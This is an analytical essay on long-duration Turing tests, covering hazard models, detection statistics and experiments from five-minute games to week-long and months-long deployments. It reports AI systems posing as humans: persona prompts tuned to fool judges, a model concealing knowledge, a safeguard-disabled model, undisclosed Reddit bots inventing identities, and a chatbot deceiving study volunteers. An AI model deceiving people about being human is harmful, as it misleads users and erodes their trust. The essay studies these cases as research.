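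The hazard may not be constant, though. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard for AI agents working on long tasks, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped this view after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

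S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, λ sets the timescale, and k sets the shape. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

Those estimates come from tasks such as programming, so they may not apply to conversation. They do show how much depends on k. Every machine in this table has a 90% chance of lasting two hours.

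| Hazard | k | Lasts 24 hours | Lasts 100 hours | Lasts 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1.5 | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Constant | 1 | 28% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| Falling, as for AI agents | 0.6 | 63% | 33% | 1% |
| Falling faster, as for humans on the same kinds of task | 0.37 | 77% | 64% | 35% |

A two-hour test can't distinguish these machines. Extrapolating from a short pass to a sustained one requires knowing how the hazard changes over time, which only longer tests can measure.

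The hazard could fall over time, because the machine may learn what its judge likes to talk about, and a judge who has made up their mind may stop looking for clues. It could also rise, because each new claim the machine makes about its life has to fit all the earlier ones. If every pair of claims has the same small chance of conflicting, the hazard grows in proportion to the number of claims already made. Judges also learn from experience and think of new questions. Even small clues that accumulate slowly make the hazard rise, since a careful judge with a 55% edge will hardly ever be sure after ten hours but will often be sure after 300.

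The hazard can also fall without the machine becoming any harder to catch. Suppose 100 judges each talk to a copy of the same machine. Fifty are alert and have a 20% chance of unmasking it in any hour, and fifty are incurious and never will. In the first hour, about 10% of the judges unmask the machine. In the eleventh hour, only about 2% of those remaining do, and in the twenty-first, about 0.2%. The rate falls because alert judges leave the test once they unmask the machine, so those remaining are increasingly the incurious ones.

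Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the falling curves for AI agents have the same problem. They can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazards rise. Running each task several times helps to separate these explanations by showing whether the same tasks keep failing. The equivalent for a Turing test would be to give each judge several machines and see whether the same judges keep catching them.

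Zhao also found that asking two AI models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same. So the first hour of a ten-year test may not match a one-hour test. A judge with ten years might also ask about harmless details first and save the difficult questions for later.

### Why no trial can prove a perpetual pass

Suppose judges question a machine for *n* independent hours and never unmask it. Its hazard, the chance *p* of being unmasked in each hour, could be zero, or it could be small enough for the machine to have been lucky. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the trial rules out higher rates with 95% confidence and leaves lower ones open. Doctors use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*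 states that zero events do not show that a treatment is safe, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked. Similarly, even a thousand hours of questioning would show very little if the judge wasn't looking for signs of a machine.

After 100 hours without detection, the hazard could still be as high as 3% an hour, and after 1,000 hours, 0.3%. In both cases, a machine with that hazard would have only about a 5% chance of going undetected for that long again. A longer trial supports a claim about a longer period, but no trial can show that a machine would pass indefinitely.

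The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century gives something closer to a best guess. If every possible hazard seemed equally likely beforehand, a machine with *n* clean hours has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of lasting *m* more. Its chance of doubling its record is about one half, and its chance of lasting for ever is zero, however long the trial. Giving a hazard of exactly zero some probability from the start would raise the chance of lasting for ever above zero, but the reason for doing so would have to come from knowing how the machine works, not from a trial.

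More modest claims can be tested. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine has at least a 90% chance of lasting a year takes about 28 machine-years without a detection. 28 independent judges could provide that by each testing the machine for one year, but their results would not cover the second year if the hazard rises.

### A win rate above 50% is also a difference

With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73%. This is better than 50% for deceiving people, but it also means that interrogators would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed their verdicts. If each game were independent, the majority of eleven reversed verdicts would identify the machine about 95% of the time. A machine that judges pick as the human more often than they pick the real person therefore has a recognisable style, even if the judges misread it.

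For this reason, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* treats 50% as the best possible score for a machine and argues that a higher one means the experiment went wrong. The first claim is right for a test of indistinguishability, but the second seems too strong. A score above 50% can also show that honest judges in a well-run experiment have a mistaken idea of how people talk, because they will pick a machine that matches that idea over a real person who doesn't.

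Judges who are usually wrong can reverse their verdicts only if they find out. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and told half the participants after each pair whether they had been right. Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, and only those with feedback improved as they went along. A few people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they were following a bad rule, but nobody with feedback was. The group without feedback also made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

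Language models acting as judges can make the same kind of mistake. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the human answer, it did systematically worse than chance because it associated longer answers with humans, although the machine usually wrote the longer ones. Correcting that one association would have made GPT-4 a useful judge.

A 73% win rate would therefore probably not last against judges who learn the truth after each game. The machine's makers could tone down whatever the judges had noticed, and the judges could look for something else. Until the win rate settles at about 50%, one side still has something to exploit. A sustained pass needs a rate of about 50% against each judge, after that judge has had a chance to learn, because an average of 50% could hide one judge who is always right and another who is always wrong. Checking this takes many games, since even 100 leave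 a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

### Real judges and real people

The figure of 270 hours assumes that the hours are independent, but those in a single long relationship aren't. If a judge takes careful spelling as a sign of a machine, a human witness who spells carefully will mislead the judge in the same way every hour. Suppose a judge's accuracy averages 55% but varies between witnesses, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The judge is then wrong more often than right about roughly a third of the witnesses, and for them more time makes a wrong majority verdict more likely. Across all witnesses, the majority verdict's accuracy would level off at about 67%. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, which requires more of them. But it divides the samples into independent groups, and ten years of letters from one person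 may be a single group.

Humans also differ from one another. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that this variety limits detection, because a detector has to avoid falsely accusing many different kinds of writer. In a long three-party test, a judge could eventually tell almost any two witnesses apart, including two humans, so finding a difference doesn't reveal which witness is the machine. If the machine writes exactly as some possible person would, the judge will learn more about that person from further messages, but not that a machine is writing them.

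Judges don't always use extra time. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test of systems that hold spoken conversations, found no significant trend in judges' accuracy with the length of the dialogue. Judges may have decided early, or the later minutes may have contained the same clues as the first. Over months, a judge may also get tired of checking, or grow fond of the witness and prefer not to know whether it is a machine. Either would lower the chance that a machine not yet detected is caught in a given month, even if the machine became no more humanlike.

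A judge who accuses a witness after one odd remark will eventually accuse a human too, because people forget what they said, change their opinions and contradict themselves. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, show the same problem in detectors that accuse a writer after a single flagged text. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of human texts will falsely accuse 63% of humans within 100 texts and 95% within 300. A machine therefore has to be accused no more often than humans are, since no human could avoid accusation forever.

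Chen and Wang propose a test that avoids this problem. The judge starts with an imaginary £1 and, before each new letter, bets on whether it will score as more or less machine-like than a letter from a collection of human writing. The judge accuses the witness of being a machine only on reaching £20. If the witness's letters have the same average score as the human ones, the judge has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however long the correspondence lasts. If the averages differ at all, the judge will eventually reach it, provided that the letters are independent and the writer doesn't change. The 5% limit protects a human witness only while their letters keep matching the collection on average. Over ten years, someone who falls ill, learns a new language or starts using an AI to tidy up their letters might stop matching it and be accused, even if a machine that stayed the same is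 not.

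## Blind experiments from five minutes to no time limit

From 1991 to 2019, chatbots competed for the Loebner Prize, which offered $25,000 to a program that could fool half the judges in a three-party test and $100,000 to one that could pass a version requiring a robot body. Temtsin and colleagues report that no program won either sum. The contest ended because its founder, Hugh Loebner, had died and the money had run out (Biever, 2023, *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*). The organisers of the 2014 event announced that Eugene Goostman had passed after five-minute conversations, in which the judges may have forgiven odd answers because it posed as a 13-year-old. In 2023, about 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, guessing whether they had chatted with a person or a language model. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that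 players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the other party was a bot.

### A thousand five-minute games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full account of the five-minute experiment and adds a fifteen-minute one. For the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order.

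Each interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one for each witness, and sent the first message in both. Messages could be up to 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row. The software delayed the machine's replies based on message length, so that instant answers wouldn't give it away. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. They didn't find out after each round whether they had been right.

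Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had 8 messages, so a typical interrogator sent each witness about four before reaching a verdict.

Each language model received a basic prompt that explained the test and supplied facts a real participant would know, such as recent news and the pay. Some also received the shy, slangy persona. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results show what a carefully prepared machine can do. They included ELIZA as a check on the interrogators, because it would have won about half its games if they had been guessing at random.

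| Machine witness | Win rate overall | Against Prolific workers | Against undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 65% | 45% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 42% | 28% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 25% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. With the persona, both models met this standard in both groups, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance, which means it was detectably different from a human.

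The standard is easier to meet with fewer games, because a modest shortfall in a small sample could be due to chance. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games against Prolific workers, which was not significantly below 50%. LLaMa won 45% of its 108 games against undergraduates, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much firmer.

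The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points, though it only told the model how to behave. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is reasonable, but a five-minute win rate must then depend heavily on a style that fits in a one-paragraph description, so it is a poor measure of what the model can do. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a shy 19-year-old.

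ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which is far more capable. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to behave like a polite assistant.

### What the interrogators asked

Small talk was the most common approach, and in half the games interrogators also asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% of games they asked directly whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested its awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather or the chat window. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined when he wrote about chess and arithmetic.

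Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful for telling models from humans. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators who sent bizarre messages or tried to override the model's instructions got the best results, but they may simply have been better interrogators.

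People mostly explained their verdicts by the witness's manner, citing its language in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. They were most accurate when they cited how directly the witness handled questions, or whether it lacked knowledge that an AI would have. To pass as human, modern models therefore have to avoid showing some of their knowledge, much as Turing's machine had to slow down its arithmetic.

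Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers with nearly every type of question. They asked more about logic and maths, and they could draw on what they shared with the human witness, such as current slang or where to eat on campus. But they still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

These games show that a well-prepared model can get through about four friendly questions, not that it can withstand aggressive probing.

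### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen then ran a version that lasted fifteen minutes, with no option to stop early. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5, which used the same persona. LLaMa-3.1-405B also used that persona.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed by the same standard as before. Each played about 150 games, which gives a 95% margin of error of

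1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.08

or eight percentage points either way. GPT-5's true win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 51% to 67%, and LLaMa's from 48% to 64%. The real margins are probably a little wider, because each interrogator judged two games and some people are better at it than others.

LLaMa with the persona and ELIZA both won less often against Prolific workers in fifteen-minute games than in five-minute games. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could easily be chance (p is about 0.1 for each), but drops this large in both would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

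This is only a hint that longer games help interrogators, because Jones and Bergen ran the five-minute and fifteen-minute versions at different times with different people, and did not randomly assign interrogators to a time limit. People may also have become more familiar with AI in between. GPT-5's lower score compared with GPT-4.5 adds little evidence, since both the model and the time limit changed.

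The number of messages had no effect on accuracy in the fifteen-minute games. Because every game lasted the same time, this result only compares talkative pairs of people with quiet ones, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of test length than it seems.

### No time limit

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They ran their experiment in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in one room and the human witness in another. Everyone first practised for as long as they liked on a dummy chatbot, and each person played only one game in one role. Once interrogators had decided, they used sticky notes to label one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN".

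The researchers planned 42 games and kept 37, excluding those spoiled by a server fault or a misunderstanding of the roles. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of the 37, or 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 100%. The abstract and the statistical tables both give this score, but one sentence in the results section swaps it with the score from a second game.

The second game was Turing's man-and-woman version. Interrogators got 16 of 37 right (43%), not significantly different from guessing. On Copeland's reading of the test, this rate is the machine's target, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it.

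Games with the machine averaged 14 minutes (median 12), and those with the man and the woman averaged 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter limits may explain why other experimenters reported passes, and recommend allowing 44 minutes for each man-and-woman game.

Most of their interrogators wanted more than five minutes but may not have needed it, since someone who took twelve minutes to decide might have given the same answer after five. The researchers could have checked by asking for a provisional verdict at five minutes.

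Their analysis found no significant effect of duration on accuracy (p = 0.17). But there was only one mistake in the 37 games against the machine, so the analysis could hardly have detected an effect there. Nearly all the mistakes came in the man-and-woman games, which show little about how time helps someone identify a machine.

### Judges with a reason to try

In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, researchers at Ariel University tried to compare an easy test with a harder one using the same model, LLaMa 3.2 1B. It is very small, with about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's games had 405 billion.

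In the simple version, a participant chatted for two minutes with one witness, which was always the machine, and then guessed whether it was human. In the enhanced version, the interrogator questioned a machine and a human for five minutes. Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions. If the interrogator was right, the interrogator and the human witness each earned an extra 50 cents, which doubled their pay.

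| Version | Correct without a humanlike prompt | Correct with a humanlike prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2 minutes, one chat | 28 of 41 (68%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Enhanced, 5 minutes, two chats | 27 of 29 (93%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Accuracy rose by 25 to 27 points, a change unlikely to be due to chance either without the prompt (p is about 0.01) or with it (p is about 0.02). The researchers conclude that AI struggles to keep up the illusion in a longer and more rigorous test. Their results support the claim about rigor but can't isolate the effect of length, since the enhanced version also added a human to compare with, a quiz and a bonus.

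The two scores also measure slightly different things. An interrogator could have been right every time in the simple version by calling every witness a machine, but the enhanced version required naming one human and one machine.

Even so, the enhanced version shows that five minutes can be enough to catch a weak machine. Conversations averaged 14 messages, compared with a median of 8 in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, perhaps because both people stood to gain from a correct verdict. Small talk can be enough to expose a machine that is bad at it. The most common topic was the weather, and 8 of the 11 interrogators who talked mainly about it were right.

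### Why the results clash

The experiments differ in almost every way that could matter. The table covers only the machines instructed to behave like a particular kind of person.

| | Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | Temtsin and colleagues | *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, enhanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B | GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B | GPT-4-Turbo | LLaMa 3.2 1B |
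| Prompt | Shy young person who uses slang | The same | Student who writes formally, in one or two sentences | Sarcastic, quirky person who makes typos |
| Judges | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Prolific workers | University members, excluding computer scientists and philosophers | Online workers with good records who passed a quiz |
| Incentive | Course credit or pay, no bonus | Pay, no bonus | No bonus | Bonus for a correct verdict |
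| Setting | Online | Online | Supervised rooms, after practice | Online |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes | Exactly 15 minutes | Unlimited, 14 minutes on average | 5 minutes |
| Verdicts that were right | 27% and 44% | 41% and 44% | 97% | 71% |

Time alone can't explain the conflicting results. Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted slightly longer than the average untimed game with GPT-4-Turbo, yet their machines passed and GPT-4-Turbo failed badly. Temtsin and colleagues also describe another researcher's experiment, in which interrogators had only seven minutes but still identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. The sample is tiny, but the result also suggests that time isn't the whole explanation.

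The prompt is a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write in formal language while also making frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student chatting to a stranger. They also told it to wait before answering, which a language model can't do unless the software around it adds the delay. In an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with a cheekier persona passed as human 54% of the time in five-minute conversations. The two-party format made passing easier, but the format alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 54% and 3%.

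The setting may have mattered as well. The closest match to GPT-4-Turbo in Jones and Bergen's games is GPT-4o without the persona, which interrogators identified about 79% of the time. If only the model and prompt mattered, the Canterbury figure should be similar, but it was 18 points higher. The difference could come from the practice session, the quiet room, the additional time or remaining differences between the models. Interrogators and witnesses in Canterbury also belonged to the same university, so interrogators could ask about places and people they both knew.

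In Jones and Bergen's experiments, adding the persona raised win rates by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for LLaMa. Replacing undergraduates with Prolific workers raised LLaMa's win rate by 19 points, and tripling the time limit lowered it by about 9, if the drop was real. Between five and fifteen minutes, the length of the test appears to matter less than who is judging and what persona the machine is given.

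Temtsin and colleagues go too far when they call the claims that language models have passed "premature" and suggest that their result may hold for other models. They tested a single model, already older than those in Jones and Bergen's experiments, with a prompt that probably held it back. Their experiment does show that a pass by one machine with one prompt doesn't extend to language models in general, and that ordinary people can be very good judges under the right conditions.

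### Does more conversation help?

Several experimenters have looked at whether judges were more accurate in longer conversations. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, accuracy rose slightly with the length of the game, but not significantly. It rose significantly in games against LLaMa and fell significantly in games against ELIZA.

Interrogators could stop whenever they liked, so those who recognised ELIZA as a machine at once had short games and those who were unsure carried on. The ELIZA result therefore probably doesn't mean that talking to it longer makes people worse at spotting it. In every untimed test, including Temtsin and colleagues', hard cases take longer, which can hide a real benefit of extra time.

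A better method is for the experimenters to set the length of each conversation. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) did this in part of *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, a *Nature Human Behaviour* study with 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests across six tasks, such as captioning images and holding a conversation. Their manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes a live three-party test in which a phone app randomly set a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, even when the human witnesses tried to pass as machines.

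Because the judges' score was perfect, the test could not show whether longer conversations improve accuracy. Judges could recognise the model in several ways, for example when it refused a question because it was an AI, or discussed technical chemistry too easily. The team therefore repeated the test with a version of LLaMa-3-70B whose safeguards they had disabled to make refusals less likely. In 188 games of up to eight exchanges, with 28 judges, accuracy was no longer perfect, and it rose with the number of exchanges. This is the most direct evidence so far that more conversation helps a judge who can ask questions, but it covers only very short conversations with a model that is now old.

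Longer conversations helped judges much less when they could only read them. Zhang and colleagues showed judges finished conversations of up to 24 messages, in which the two speakers hadn't been trying to identify each other. Judges called the human speakers human 66% of the time and the AI speakers AI 47% of the time. Both figures improved only slightly with longer conversations. Some conversations ran to 48 messages, and in those the newest models passed as human less often than in shorter ones.

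GPT-3.5 was among the better imitators in these finished conversations, yet the live judges identified it every time. Being able to choose the questions probably explains much of the gap, though the live judges could also compare the machine with a human and notice how fast each replied. An extra hour is far more useful to a judge who can ask questions than to one who just has more to read.

Reading longer discussions may even make people less accurate. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a model in reply to the same post. Participants picked the real discussion 61% of the time. Length had no significant effect overall, but accuracy rose up to eight comments and then fell to nearly chance at sixteen. Only accuracy at eight comments differed significantly from accuracy at one,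 so the pattern may be a fluke. If the drop is real, the readers may have got tired.

The most accurate readers in that experiment mentioned tone most often, then formality. This fits the suspicion that formal language hurt GPT-4-Turbo in New Zealand.

In speech, machines have failed so quickly that the length of the test has hardly mattered. In *Human or Machine?*, 397 listeners heard recordings of nine systems, typically 20 seconds to a minute long. They took the systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time, while they recognised real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems scored close to humans on remembering what someone had said and on staying logical, but their rhythm, emotion and manner gave them away. Remembering a conversation for a minute is weak evidence of being able to remember it for a month, but these systems would have failed at either length because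 of how they sounded.

### AI judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find clues that human judges missed. The software was given transcripts of 557 of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and had to identify the human witness in each pair of conversations. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games.

GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, was right 89% of the time from the witnesses' messages alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while some smaller and older models did no better than guessing. So most five-minute games contained enough evidence to identify the machine, but the interrogators missed it. Under the AUROC limit for three-party tests, a judge can expect to reach 89% only if the total variation distance between the human and machine transcripts averages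 at least about 0.54.

GPTZero's results also confirmed that comparing two witnesses makes a judge's task easier. Its accuracy was only 77% when it classified one conversation at a time.

The persona prompt misled the language models acting as judges nearly as much as it misled people:

| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when the machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
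| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in word choice, did about as well with the persona as without it. But it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's sentences aren't the output of a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues note that the best judges were newer than the machines they were judging and may have been trained on similar text. These judges might do worse against current models.

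Longer transcripts didn't steadily improve the software's accuracy either. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% across groups of transcripts of different lengths, with no clear trend, and the longest group contained few games.

Other experiments also show that software can find clues that people miss, though not every chatbot can. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the same kind of short answers as people did, it scored about 2 on a scale where zero means guessing. People scored 0.8 when asked to pick the machine's answer and 0.3 when asked to pick the human's. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples recognised AI-written sentences from conversations 67% of the time. Human judges, who could read the whole conversation, managed 47%. In the speech study, nine general-purpose AI models were unreliable judges, and only a model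 the researchers trained for the task did well.

Given these results, a sustained pass is harder if the rules allow judges to use software. A judge who exchanges letters with a machine for ten years could run them through a detector at any time. Whether the rules should allow detectors depends on the purpose of the test. If a detector identifies a machine by its word frequencies, that shows the machine writes differently from a person, but not that a person can do anything in writing that the machine can't. For estimating capability, it would be more useful to know what a skilled human interrogator could detect by asking questions.

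### Nobody here tested for an hour

None of these experimenters planned games of an hour or more. The longest fixed limit in the recent language-model tests was fifteen minutes, and the Loebner Prize reached twenty-five minutes with much weaker programs. Jones and Bergen leave tests of "an hour or multiple hours" to future work, and studies that last a week or more are mostly field observations. Kurzweil's two-hour interviews are eight times as long as the longest test passed in these experiments.

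An hour-long test would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 55% to 45% between fifteen minutes and an hour, researchers would need about 390 games at each length. With two people in every game, the hour-long games would take about 780 hours of participants' time, compared with roughly 200 for Jones and Bergen's whole fifteen-minute experiment. The researchers would also have to assign people to the two lengths at random and keep the model and prompt the same, which none of the comparisons between five and fifteen minutes did.

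Better judges might make more difference than more time, though the evidence on expertise is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. But in the speech study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar, and the 33 AI experts in Zhang and colleagues' study were better than other people at recognising AI-written text. Self-reported familiarity is a crude measure, and few of the people in Jones and Bergen's experiments would have had professional experience of making models fail.

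A cheaper design would ask each interrogator for a private verdict after 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes of the same game. Every game would show whether extra time changed that person's mind, and in which direction. But people who commit to an answer at five minutes may spend the rest of the game defending it.

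## Observations lasting days to months

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had people write to a machine for a week without telling them that it was one. The researchers were studying romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks building trust by text before asking for money. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, a person and a language model posing as one, and agreed to spend at least fifteen minutes a day on each. The conversations stayed platonic, and 22 people finished. At the minimum pace, each spent an hour and three quarters with the machine, seven times the length of Jones and Bergen's longer games.

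Nobody had told the volunteers to look for a machine. Some had brief doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write the answers, and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. When the machine forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, people accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. They sent it most of their messages and, on average, trusted it more than the human partner.

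Gressel and colleagues then told the participants that one partner had been a language model, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. The researchers think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias, with people reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. That may explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, but not why people chose correctly. If the partners had been indistinguishable, participants looking back would have found suspicious oddities in the human about half the time, and the chance of at least 20 correct guesses out of 22 would have been about 1 in 16,500.

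The final question amounts to a three-party test after a week of conversation. The machine won 9% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5 after fifteen minutes. The extra time may not explain the difference, because the model was older and the researchers didn't ask for a verdict on the first day. The machine was also much more attentive than the human partners, who weren't trying to prove they were human, so one strong impression may have been enough to identify it. With only 22 people, the true share of correct answers could be between about 72% and 97%. Even so, once people knew that one of their partners was a machine, they could identify it from memory of the same messages that had earlier convinced them it was human.

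### Four months on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum had about 3.8 million members and did not allow undisclosed AI. The accounts invented personal histories, and one claimed to be a trauma counsellor. For each post, the software drafted sixteen replies and chose the best, and a researcher checked that reply for harm before it was posted. Users therefore saw only selected and checked replies, which are easier to get right than live conversation.

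*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft that the researchers later decided not to publish, reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. People were reading them, since 9% to 18% of the comments analysed, depending on the version of the system, earned a "delta", which users award to a reply that has changed their view.

The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because members may not have felt free to complain. When the moderators announced the experiment, they reassured members that discussing the fake accounts would not break the forum's Rule 3 (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). This suggests that publicly accusing someone of being a bot normally could break that rule, so some users may have kept suspicions to themselves.

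*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The bans don't show that anyone recognised a machine from its writing, because Reddit may have been reacting to how the new accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, asks why, if Reddit could detect the accounts, it waited for the moderators to complain before acting.

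No user unmasked the remaining accounts. The researchers told the moderators about them in March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

Someone who had collected the comments might have noticed an odd pattern that would be hard to see in a single comment. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. Nearly all claimed some kind of authority, such as personal experience or an outside source, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person. Earlier research on the forum had found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority. The comparison is rough, since a language model did the labelling and the human comments came from other threads.

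### Fake people and popular machines

Other exposed accounts are harder to interpret. In Wired's *My AI Agent 'Cofounder' Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*, the journalist Evan Ratliff describes creating an AI agent called Kyle Law and then, in July 2025, founding a start-up with it as co-founder. The TechStuff podcast episode *LinkedIn Loved This AI Agent. And Then They Banned It* describes how Kyle's posts drew regular engagement and an invitation to speak to LinkedIn's marketing team, before LinkedIn banned it for not being a person. But Ratliff was documenting the company on another podcast, so some of the people who dealt with Kyle may have known it was an AI, and the account's popularity does not show that they mistook it for a human.

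In other cases, the person was fake, but AI may not have produced any of the conversation. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an agency that pitched stories to journalists through invented staff, some with AI-generated faces. A human employee could have written every email. *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments* (Tangermann, 2026) describes men flirting with AI-generated women in videos, apparently without realising that the women don't exist. Fooling these viewers is much easier than passing a Turing test, because a video doesn't have to answer questions.

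People who know that an account is run by AI may end the conversation immediately. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an account, openly labelled as AI, that posted fact-checks under YouTube videos. Some users debated with it, but one replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further.

### Companion chatbots

Many users of companion chatbots know that they are talking to a machine, and some talk to the same one for months or years. These are probably the longest conversations that people have with machines, but they aren't Turing tests, because the user isn't trying to decide whether the companion is human. If a companion forgets the name of the user's mother, the user can correct it and carry on. A relationship could survive hundreds of mistakes, any one of which might have exposed a machine in an adversarial test.

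People will talk to companion chatbots for long enough to make a sustained test possible, but a friendly user would make a poor judge. Gressel and colleagues' participants forgave memory lapses after a few days, in someone they believed was human and had no particular reason to protect. A user who has confided in a companion for two years has more reason to be forgiving and may not want to look for faults.

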